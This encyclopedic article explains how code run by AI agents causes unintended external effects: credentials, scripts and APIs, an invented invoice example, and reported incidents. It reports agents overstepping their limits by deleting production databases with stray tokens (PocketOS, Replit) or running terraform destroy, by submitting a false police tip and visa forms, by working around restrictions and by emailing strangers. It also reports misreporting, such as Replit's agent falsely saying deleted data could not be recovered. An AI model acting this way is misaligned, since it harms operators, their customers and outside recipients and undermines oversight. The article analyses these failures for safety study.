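# Unintended external side effects of code run by AI agents

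## How code written by an agent comes to act on the outside world

Unintended external side effects are unwanted changes that an AI agent's code makes to systems outside the machine it runs on. For example, a script might send emails, file a form, spend money or delete a record when its task didn't call for it. The problem arose once language models began to run the code they write. When a chatbot writes a faulty script, it does no harm until a person runs it, and that person has a chance to read it first, whereas an agent runs the script itself.

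An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code or calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Its operator is the person or organisation that gives it the task and the access. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning, and a "harness" supplies its instructions and guardrails. Tools are the services it can use, such as email or expense software, and the environment determines which files, websites and systems it can reach. Whether an agent is dangerous can therefore depend on which computer it runs on.

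An external side effect is a change that running code makes outside its machine or sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code can reach). Programmers use "side effect" for anything a function does besides returning a value, and most side effects are what the program is for, as when a mail client sends mail. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, limits its questions to agents that can affect "external state", meaning persistent changes outside the agent system itself. This seems to include deleting a file on the operator's own laptop, which is not external under the narrower definition above. A sent email, a card charge and a deleted record in a hosted database are external under both definitions.

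Early agents mostly acted by writing a line of structured text that named one tool and its arguments, which surrounding software then carried out. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed that the agent write Python instead, and compared the formats across 17 models. On 82 tasks that needed several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with plain text commands, and took 5.5 turns on average instead of 7.7. Those models are long out of date, but the reasons for the advantage still hold. Code has loops and conditions, and it can import existing software. The second reason matters most for side effects, because an agent that runs Python can do whatever the installed packages and network access allow, and its operator can't list those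 actions as easily as the functions of six chosen tools.

### The path from a call to a change

Four things have to happen before an agent's text alters somebody else's system.

The agent writes a call, a line of code that names a function and the data to pass to it. The call has no effect until it runs. The agent may have read the function's documentation, or it may be guessing from the name and from similar libraries. Many wrong guesses are harmless because the function does not exist and the program stops with an error. A wrong guess is dangerous when the function exists but does something other than what the agent expected, because no error stops the program.

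The code then runs with whatever credentials it can reach. A credential is a key, token or password that lets code act on a service, and its scope is the set of actions it allows. Developers often keep credentials in environment variables, named settings that the operating system passes to every program it starts, so a script can pick up a key that nobody meant to give it. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (2026) says that commands run by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inherit all of the user's variables by default, except those a built-in filter removes because their names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN. A password stored under the name BILLING_AUTH would pass such a filter. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows a stricter setting, in which the operator lists the few variables that may go through. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a still stricter approach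 in the web version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The credentials for the code repository never enter the sandbox, and a separate service attaches the real token only after checking what the agent is trying to do.

The code then sends a request out of the machine, usually to an API, the interface through which a program uses another service. The request includes the credential and the data. Network rules can still block it at this point, but the operator cannot recall it once it gets through.

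Finally, the receiving service checks the credential and, if its scope covers the action, performs it. The service generally cannot distinguish a deliberate instruction from an experiment, because the two requests are identical. It may also do more than the request specified. For example, adding a record to a customer database can trigger a welcome email through rules that the customer team wrote years ago and that are not in the agent's script.

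Code can act on outside systems without a credential, for example by submitting a public web form that is open to anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour it found, including the company's model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

### One call or a script

A single tool call is easy to inspect. If an agent proposes `{"tool": "send_reminder", "invoice": "1042"}`, a person or a simple program can see that it will contact one customer about one invoice, and can refuse it. A script shows much less about the individual calls it will make. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking 20 employees' expenses against their budgets. This takes 20 round trips through the model with individual tool calls, but a single script can run all 20 lookups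 in a loop and return only the names of those who overspent.

In that design, execution pauses each time the script reaches a tool call. The operator's own software then carries out the call and supplies the result, though it could also refuse to make it. The model does not see the intermediate results, so it cannot notice halfway through that something is going wrong. An ordinary script with network access and a key runs from top to bottom without pausing, and no one sees anything until the final output.

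A user who approves a command may not know how many external requests it will send. Anthropic describes Claude Code as read-only by default, with the agent asking before it runs a command. The user can approve the command once or allow it automatically from then on. A command such as `python report.py` may send one request or several hundred, and the user cannot always tell how many by reading the file. For example, a loop that sends a request for each customer on a list looks the same whether the list holds three names or thirty thousand.

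Operators have a financial reason to let agents call tools from code. Providers charge by the token, a short chunk of text, so every result that passes through the model adds to the bill. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, Anthropic measured about 38% fewer billed input tokens when the agent called its tools from code, with no loss of accuracy. This saving comes from keeping intermediate results away from the model, which might have caught a mistake in them. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, about a standard for connecting agents to outside services, gives an example in which token use falls from 150,000 to 2,000, in this case because the agent loads only the tool descriptions it needs for its current task.

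The same article recommends that agents save working code as functions to call again later. An earlier survey, *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (2024), describes several systems that do this, including one in which a stronger model writes functions for a weaker one to use. Reusing a function saves effort, but its code is checked, if at all, when the agent first writes it. When the agent calls the function later, it sees only a name and perhaps a one-line description, and any side effect in the body happens again with each call.

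### An invented example: the overdue invoices

Suppose a small software company asks its agent to list the overdue invoices. The agent works in a terminal on a developer's laptop, where an environment variable holds the key to the live billing account. The finance team will want the list every week, so the agent writes a function to produce it. To make the list more useful, the agent also decides to add a column showing whether each customer has had a reminder, and it finds a method called `remind` that returns a reminder's status.

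```python
import os
from billing import Client                # invented billing service

client = Client(auth=os.environ["BILLING_AUTH"])

def list_overdue_invoices():
    invoices = client.invoices.list(status="overdue")
    for invoice in invoices:
        invoice.reminder = client.invoices.remind(invoice.id)
    return invoices

print(len(list_overdue_invoices()))       # the agent's test run
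```

The method returns a status, but only after sending the reminder. The last line, which the agent adds to test its work, prints the correct count of 240, and the agent reports that the function works. By then 240 customers, one for each invoice, have received a demand for payment that nobody at the company decided to send. The agent then saves the function under a name that doesn't indicate that it sends reminders. When someone asks for the list again next Monday, it will send a reminder to every customer who still has not paid.

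The developer might have expected the test to run against staging, a copy of the system used for trying things out, rather than production, the live system that users depend on. The key determines which of the two the test will reach, and nothing in the code shows which it will be.

### Effects and authority

A little notation makes the trouble easier to state. Let *p* be the text of a program, *x* its inputs and *c* the credentials it runs with. Write *E*(*p*, *x*, *c*) for the set of outside changes the program makes under those conditions, and *A* for the set of outside changes the operator authorised, including any that the operator would have approved if asked. The unintended effects are then

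*U* = *E*(*p*, *x*, *c*) \ *A*,

that is, everything in *E* that is not in *A*. Listing invoices calls for no outside change at all, so in the example *A* is empty and *U* contains all 240 emails. Had the company asked the agent to remind customers more than 60 days late, and had 90 of the 240 been that late, *A* would hold 90 emails and *U* the other 150.

*E* depends on *x* and *c* as much as on *p*. The function above has different effects under different conditions, though not a character of it changes:

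| Credential | Overdue invoices | Outside changes (*E*) | Unintended (*U*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live key, full scope | 240 | 240 reminder emails | 240 emails |
| Live key, full scope | none | none | none |
| Live key, reading only | 240 | none: the service refuses the first reminder and the script stops | none |
| Staging key | 240 made-up ones | test messages to made-up customers | none |

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested how credentials change the effects of an agent's decisions by comparing the same decisions under broad and narrow credentials. In one scenario, an agent asked only to search a mailbox also attempted an action outside that task. With a broad token, the mail service accepted the request and its records changed, but with a token limited to the task, it returned 403, the standard code for a refusal, and nothing changed. In another scenario, about sharing a calendar,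 even the request with the broad token returned only a 404, "not found", and caused no harm. The effect therefore also depends on what the outside system contains. The study concerns instructions that an attacker plants in what the agent reads, but a service handles a request the same way whether it results from an attack or a misunderstanding.

Reading the code is therefore not enough to determine what it will do. A careful reader of the invoice function could learn that it may send reminders, but not that it will send 240 real ones without also knowing which key is loaded and what the billing account contains that afternoon. A method's name also may not show whether it changes anything.

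*A* is harder to determine than *E*, because operators seldom write it out. They say "list the overdue invoices" and leave the rest to common sense. The scope of the credential is a poor substitute, because a billing key typically allows far more than any one task needs. In the accident with the invoices, the key allowed reminders that the operator had not authorized.

*A* can also change over time. For example, permission to send reminders on Monday may not cover sending them again on Thursday. In *Lingering Authority* (2026), a permission that an agent needs for one stage of a task ends when that stage does. Its system, PORTICO, withdrew permissions at that point and refused later attempts to use them, while a comparison system that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten attempts. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) uses a "ceiling", a limit on effects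 set by the user, which is close to *A*. It treats any effect outside every ceiling as a breach. It also counts a case that the formula for *U* misses, in which a permission is reused after the agent has changed in a way the permission did not allow for, such as moving to a model from another provider. This is a breach even when every effect stays below the ceiling. The simpler definition is usually enough for accidents, provided that *A* means what the operator authorises at the moment the code runs.

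### Accidents, attacks and wrong code

NIST separates three sources of risk in agents: attacks through hostile data, backdoors placed in a model, and the behaviour of uncompromised models. Accidents belong to the third. NIST's examples of it are models that game their instructions or pursue misaligned goals, but the invoice case involved neither and resulted from a misread method name. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) use the term "operational safety" for such accidents, which they define as unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use. They trace the problem to the shift from tools that suggest code to tools that execute it. Their category is wider than external side effects, since it includes files lost on the user's own machine and false reports of success.

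An attack can produce the same emails, for example if a hostile message in the company's inbox tells the agent to send reminders to everybody. But the cause affects which safeguards work. A filter that looks for planted instructions won't catch a misread method name, while a key that can only read invoices stops the emails in both cases.

A harmful side effect is different from an incorrect output. If the function had missed every invoice that fell due last week, the finance team would have had a bad list, but no customer would have heard about it. Instead, the function returns the right list but causes harm elsewhere, so it will pass a test that compares its output with the expected answer. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found this pattern in coding agents more generally. They overstepped the bounds of a task while appearing to complete it, in ways that checks on the finished work did not reveal.

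"Unintended" means unintended by the operator throughout. The agent in the example made an honest mistake, insofar as a model can make one, but the emails would be just as unintended if another agent sent the reminders on purpose because it judged that the company would welcome the money. Anthropic's October 2026 account includes more deliberate cases like this, in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee.

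## Emails, form submissions and uploads that reach real recipients

An agent can often message strangers with much less access than the billing key provided in the invoice example. It needs only a browser to submit a public form, and with an email account it can write to anyone whose address it finds or guesses.

### Test content sent to a live address

Programmers test code with made-up data. To check a sign-up function, an agent might register an imaginary John Smith and see whether the function returns an error. If the function also sends a welcome email, a real person may receive it, depending on the address the agent made up. Internet standards reserve example.com and a few other domains for testing and examples, so mail to `john@example.com` reaches nobody. An address like `john.smith@gmail.com` looks just as fictional but almost certainly belongs to someone.

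Web forms have no equivalent of example.com, the domain reserved for use in examples. The page's code sets the destination, and whatever the agent enters goes there when it submits the form. For example, made-up answers on a complaint form go to the same office as real complaints.

### The Philadelphia homicide tip

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test on the live internet with Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's description of the task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", meaning the model had to think of something a visitor might do on a page and then do it. Anthropic had banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal data and "destructive" submissions, but had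 not told the model whether it could submit ordinary forms.

One of the random pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about open homicide cases. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July the model filled in the tip form for a real killing and submitted it. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, and said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, but left the name and contact fields empty. The page didn't describe a perpetrator, so the model had invented the description as well as the sighting.

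Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September, ten weeks later. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the company began reviewing old test transcripts in July. It started with its cybersecurity tests and left what it considered lower-risk tests, including this one, until last. It ended the test the day it found the tip and added a validation step for future tests.

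The police heard about it more than a week after that. The department gives the date as 7 October, but Anthropic wrote in its report that it shared the finding on 8 October, after completing its technical review. The two sides also met on 8 October, which may explain the difference. By the department's date, 81 days had passed since the submission.

Officers then searched their records and found that the website had stored the tip and generated an email about it that went to a spam folder. Nobody had read the email, and the tip never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, the unit that vets such information. The department saw no sign of a breach. Its statement called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable." According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the statement also said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their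 systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

The known effect on the police was therefore small. Officers had to search for the tip, meet the company and answer the press, but no detective followed a false lead. Bonifacic (2026), in *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, likewise wrote that the tip did not seem to have diverted police resources.

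Anthropic says Claude seems to have been producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. This is plausible, since the task called for examples and the model had nothing to gain from a false tip. The company also attributes most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because nothing on the police page blocked the model and the test gave it no reason to stop.

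### Why the list of forbidden actions failed

Anthropic's instructions to the model were a denylist, which forbids certain actions and allows everything else. The list was clearly written with side effects in mind, because it banned purchases, new accounts and destructive submissions, all of which change other people's systems. It still failed in more than one way.

The plainest gap is that submitting a form was not on it. Let *E* and *A* again be the changes the code makes and those the operator authorised, and let *F* be the changes that the instructions forbid. Even a model that obeys perfectly can still cause

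(*E* \ *A*) \ *F*,

which is every unauthorised change that the author of the list did not think of. The list has to be complete to make this set empty, and on randomly selected webpages nobody can know in advance what the forms do.

The word "destructive" might have covered the tip, but only if the model had understood it broadly. A false witness statement doesn't delete anything or break a website. To see that it could do damage, the model would have had to think about the detectives who might act on it and the victim's family. Deleting a file is more obviously destructive, and a programmer who reads the word in a list of instructions will probably think of deletion first.

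The rule against entering personal data may have made the tip worse. It gave Claude a good reason to leave the name and contact fields blank, although nobody has shown that this is why Claude did so. On a police site, a test entry with no name becomes an anonymous tip. If Claude had typed "Test User" and a company address, an officer could have recognised the entry as a test or asked about it.

A ban on all form submissions would have prevented the tip, but it would also have prevented much of the test, because a library's search box and a shop's sort-by-price menu are forms too. A narrower rule would be an allowlist that lets the model submit searches and filters and refuses everything else. If the list omits an action the model needs, the result is a failed task instead of an unwanted message, and whoever runs the test will notice the failure quickly. The model still has to judge whether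 a particular box is a search box, so the rule works better when software outside the model enforces it.

An explicit ban does not always work either. In another Anthropic test that Novaknown describes, Claude had instructions to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Several times it submitted the form by mistake because it expected another confirmation page. It had apparently understood the instruction but was wrong about what the button would do. People make this mistake too, since some websites show a summary to confirm, others send everything at the first click, and a button marked "Continue" can do either.

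Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas through the US State Department's public website. This may be the same case, since the company does not name the sites involved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents sent them after practice environments failed to load. All 20 were incomplete, and the department had processed none of them when reviewers found the activity. This case fits "persistence" much better than the tip does. If the practice version of a site does not load, an agent can often find the real one, and the real form may look just like the copy.

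Anthropic's later response relied less on wording. It switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built tooling that blocked all of the described cases in the company's tests.

### A vague goal and strangers' inboxes

AI Village is an experiment run by the non-profit Sage in which several AI agents, each with its own computer and email account, pursue a shared goal while anyone can watch. In December 2025 Sage gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. On Christmas Day an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, to thank him for his contributions to computing.

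Pike had not asked for the email and had no connection with the project. He posted an obscene reply on Bluesky, attacking the AI industry for its waste and for having its machines thank him for striving for simpler software. He said he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. Other well-known programmers received similar messages.

The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025). The agent had found Pike's address through GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Adding ".patch" to the web address of a published change shows the change as plain text, including its author's email address. Programmers publish their addresses this way so that others can ask about the code, or because the software does it by default. An agent looking for a way to contact someone can easily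 mistake being able to find an address for having permission to use it.

This email was not clearly unintended. The organisers had supplied the email accounts and chosen the goal, and a thank-you note is an obvious response to being told to be kind. They also knew that the agents wrote to strangers. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which they had published that November, reported that Claude agents sent about 300 emails to non-governmental organisations and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors or made-up claims, but few did any harm because the agents had also made up most of the addresses.

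The organisers had, in effect, left *A* undefined, because they authorised acts of kindness without deciding whether these included contacting people who had not agreed to take part. After the complaints, Adam Binksmith of AI Village replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails. This adds another item to a list of forbidden actions. It covers future thank-you emails, but unless the agents interpret it broadly, it does not cover comments on a stranger's blog or unwanted changes proposed to a volunteer's software project.

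The agents had also worked towards something easy to count. An agent can record an act of kindness as done within minutes by sending an email, but it is harder to find out whether the recipient felt any better. Pike's public outburst showed that he did not. The same problem arises with more ordinary goals. If a small business tells an agent to "get the word out", the agent may judge its success by the number of emails sent, even when the recipients consider them spam.

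### Messages and files sent on a user's behalf

The email to Pike was signed as coming from an AI, so he could see at once that a machine had written it. But an AI personal assistant usually writes from its user's own account, so the recipient has good reason to take the message as the user's own words. If the assistant declines an invitation or accepts a price, the user may have to honour the answer or explain why they won't. The AI assistant Instinct sent an email without approval, and models have done the same in tests. Upstox's *Claude AI model showed signs of covert sabotage, aided chemical weapons research* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 taking unauthorised actions such as sending emails.

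A person normally rereads a draft before sending it, but an agent can write and send a message in two adjacent lines of a script, or in a single call. A user who says "reply to Maria about Thursday" may want the agent to send the reply or only to draft it.

Uploads differ from emails in that the agent may not think of them as communication at all. Suppose a user gives an agent a photograph and asks where it was taken. The agent finds a search service that accepts only the web address of an image, while the photograph is a file in its sandbox. The obvious solution takes two lines:

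```python
link = image_host.upload("photo.jpg")     # invented services
matches = photo_search.find(link)
```

The second line does what the user asked for, but the first uploads the photograph to another company's server, where anyone with the link may be able to open it. The agent needs the link for only a few seconds, but the file can stay there for years. Some hosts also return a deletion key, which this script discards because it keeps only the link.

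OpenAI's agents sent 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside image-hosting sites. Giving an image to ChatGPT does not authorise its publication elsewhere, and users can't reasonably be expected to foresee that possibility and forbid it. The hosting companies were the immediate recipients, but any harm falls on the users and depends on what the images showed and who opened them. Exposing a photograph of a passport or a rash could do more harm than exposing a holiday snapshot of a beach, but an agent that treats the file only as input for its next step has little reason to distinguish between them.

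### Whether the harm is trivial

Anthropic says the incidents in its October report had "minimal real-world impact". On the known facts, this is right about the tip and the visa forms, because nobody acted on either. Pike lost a few minutes and got angry. Most people delete several unwanted emails a day, so it is reasonable to ask why a few more should matter.

The volume of stray messages is a weak reason for concern when they are spread thinly, though it is the reason usually given. To illustrate with invented numbers, if agents carry out a million tasks a day and one task in 10,000 sends a stray message that wastes five minutes, 100 recipients together lose a little over eight hours a day, far less than people lose to ordinary spam.

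Some recipients get far more stray messages than others, however. A single script with a loop can send thousands, as in the invoice example, and copies of an agent given the same task tend to contact the same places. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications reached one website in one month. Public offices and well-known programmers are easy to find, and a tip line must accept messages from strangers to work. Recipients like these would notice a rise in volume long before the average person did.

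False content can take up far more of a recipient's time than spam usually does. A recipient can delete an advertisement after a glance, but a police officer who reads a possible sighting has to decide whether to check it, and checking takes far longer than reading. The Philadelphia tip was vague and anonymous, which limited what anyone could have done with it. A tip that named a car or a person might have led detectives to an innocent person, and nothing in the test ruled out such a tip. Novaknown points out that the impact stayed small because of a spam filter in Philadelphia and the department's review rules, neither of which Anthropic controlled. A spam filter is also an unreliable safeguard, since a more capable model may write a more convincing tip.

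A sender also cannot take back a delivered message. The email protocol has no command to withdraw a message once the recipient's mail server has accepted it. The "recall" feature in some office software generally works only within one organisation, and "undo send" buttons work by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. After delivery the sender can only write again, which takes more of the recipient's time and helps only if the second message arrives before anyone acts on the first. In Philadelphia the correction took 81 days, which would have been far too late to spare a detective the work if one had opened the tip in July.

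## Scripts that alter or delete live systems

Unlike a delivered email, which the sender cannot withdraw, deleted customer records may be recoverable if a copy survives. In most of the cases below, the operator kept these records on servers rented from a hosting company, where one request can delete years of work. The operator notices the loss first, but its customers can lose just as much, and they may not know that it uses an agent.

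In the fullest version of this accident, an agent working on a harmless task in staging meets an obstacle, such as a password that does not work, and looks for a way around it. It finds a credential created for another purpose and uses it to send a valid request that turns out to target the live system. Many reported cases lack one or more of these steps.

### From a test task to a live database

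Developers build staging environments to resemble production so that tests in staging predict what will happen in production. The two therefore have the same tables and run the same code, and often differ only in an address or identifier, so an agent can easily mistake one for the other.

In July 2026 a developer lost the contents of a personal website, as Alexander Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, and the agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's tables in step with a program's code. Some Prisma commands need a "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including the user accounts and reviews. Two tables disappeared altogether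 because the outdated instructions for rebuilding the database omitted them. Backups and other sources held most of the lost information.

Stale information can also mislead an agent about what is live. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old document and tried to overwrite a working production environment with redundant code. They counted destructive operations in 134 of their 547 confirmed failures, though many of these destroyed only files on the user's own machine.

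The agent also needs a credential that works on the live system. Besides environment variables, developers keep tokens in files that an agent can read. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside services, which found that 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. These typically work for anyone who holds them until they expire or somebody cancels them. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran current models in them. In their version of the Australian Medicare case, five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions.

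A token is a string of random characters, so neither the agent nor its operator can tell what it allows by looking at it. Excessive scope often goes unnoticed because nothing bad happens. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose agents ran without approval prompts and could reach production databases. Two of the agents issued `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table, on live systems. The team lost nothing because both were temporary tables that the developers meant to rebuild, but on a different task the agents could have deleted a table that mattered.

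Many services delete whatever a request names without asking for confirmation. Programmers designed APIs for scripts, which can't answer prompts, and command-line tools that do ask usually have an option to skip the question. Prisma admits that when a data-loss warning stopped an unattended command, its error message included the option to override the warning. An agent trying to make the command succeed would add that option. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the production database.

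Backups should limit the damage, but some hosting companies store them with the data or delete them along with it. Such a backup can restore a few rows that a script overwrote by mistake, but it can't help after a request to delete the whole database.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, posted his account the next day under the title *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

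The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials did not match. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk on which the hosting company Railway stored the data.

To do this, the agent needed a Railway token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request containing the operation `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits that did not include the word "production". Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume, and the whole process took nine seconds.

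The deletion also removed the backups, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. He alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, the company still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

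The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer. By then he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, but with three months of records missing. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a 27 April message from Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, the recovery took less than an hour once Cooper stepped in. If so, most of the delay came before the successful recovery began.

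Crane also published the agent's explanation, which he called a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked the identifier or read Railway's documentation. The explanation fits the facts, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake can give a plausible reason that isn't the real one.

The explanation is more useful for the safety rule it quotes, which banned "destructive/irreversible git commands" (git is a program that records versions of code). Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. Anthropic's instructions for the Philadelphia test had a similar gap, although this agent wrote afterwards that the rule should have covered what it did.

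### Where Crane and Railway differ

Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in the post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He and Crane agree that nobody told the agent to delete the volume and that the API deleted it immediately. If a person had deleted the volume through Railway's website, the company would have waited 48 hours before erasing it. Railway has since added this delay to the API.

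Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so each one was effectively a master key. Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. Crane's token had the widest scope, which Abdelwahab blamed partly on a token-creation process that did not make the choice of scope clear.

Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, and one limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume. But Crane needed his token to manage the company's domains, presumably including the live ones. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in the projects they reach, not the operations they allow, so a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete its volumes. Railway did offer finer permissions for outside apps that a user logs in to, but Crane was using its command-line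 tool.

They also disagree about the backups. Crane wrote that they were in the deleted volume, and he quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. He does not say which copy the company used. Much of the difference is because Crane wrote before the recovery and Abdelwahab after it. Still, Crane could not see any surviving copy that Saturday, so it did not help the rental businesses that day.

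### The Terraform deletion

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost the platform behind DataTalks.Club, his free programming courses, after he approved a destructive command from an AI agent. The agent was using access he meant it to have, not a stray credential it had found. He described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

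Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a "state file", and if a resource is missing from that file, Terraform acts as if it does not exist. Claude advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

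He had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began creating all of them again. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalled that Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources when he expected five or six. He had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so Terraform had already started by the time he noticed. He stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates.

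While Claude worked, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop. Claude unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. Claude then proposed to finish the job with `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought the file listed only the duplicates, so he let the command run.

In the notation of the first section, the input *x* changed while the program *p* and the credentials *c* stayed the same. `terraform destroy` would have removed the duplicates if it had used the new state file, but with the old one it removed the live database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the old state file to arrive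 before the cleanup had finished.

The database held two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups disappeared with it. Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. Amazon's staff found a backup that he could not see from his account. They restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

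### Replit and the shared database

The problem became widely known through an earlier case, in July 2025, on Replit, a platform where people build apps by describing them to an agent. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app there when the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and a similar number of company profiles. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody may change anything, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr. He had also assumed that the preview of his app had its own database, but it shared one with the live version.

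The agent falsely told him that he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025). Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still cause changes there indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, Replit makes the same changes to the production database when the user publishes the app, after flagging any that could remove data and asking for approval.

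### The dispute over the cause

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and left the model's share for a later post. Many readers blamed Crane, as Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. Grigorev wrote that his accident was his own fault and has since said he does not blame Claude. One way to compare these views is to ask what each party could have changed to prevent the loss.

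| Case | The agent | The operator | The provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Ask before deleting the volume | Keep the token where the agent cannot read it | Delay deletions through the API |
| DataTalks.Club | Check the state file before running `destroy` | Refuse the command, or turn on deletion protection for the database | Turn on deletion protection by default |
| Replit | Obey the code freeze | Keep real records out of an unfinished app | Separate the two databases |

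In each case, any one of these changes would probably have been enough, so more than one party can be right that another could have prevented the incident. But some changes were more reliable than others. At PocketOS, the most reliable was keeping the token out of the agent's reach, because the agent could not then have used it to send the request. For Replit, it was using separate databases. Deletion protection would have saved Grigorev's database, the only part he could not quickly rebuild, whereas relying on him to refuse the command depended on him noticing the swapped file.

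Wang and colleagues tested the Replit explanation by experiment. They built a code project whose automatic tests ran against the live database, and a second version whose tests used a temporary one. Agents then had to fix a bug in each. For a model *M*, let *H* be the hazard, here the shared database, and *h* the harm, here the loss of live rows. The effect of the hazard is

τ<sub>*M*</sub> = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)],

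where "do" means that the researchers set the condition themselves. The agents wiped the live rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 sessions without it.

The zero in the second version is less informative than it looks because, by design, even a reckless agent could not do the damage there. The figure for the shared database shows that an agent can destroy live data while fixing an ordinary bug. But about half of those sessions did no harm, so the agents' choices mattered too. The experiment also simplifies the original accident, in which, according to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries returned no results.

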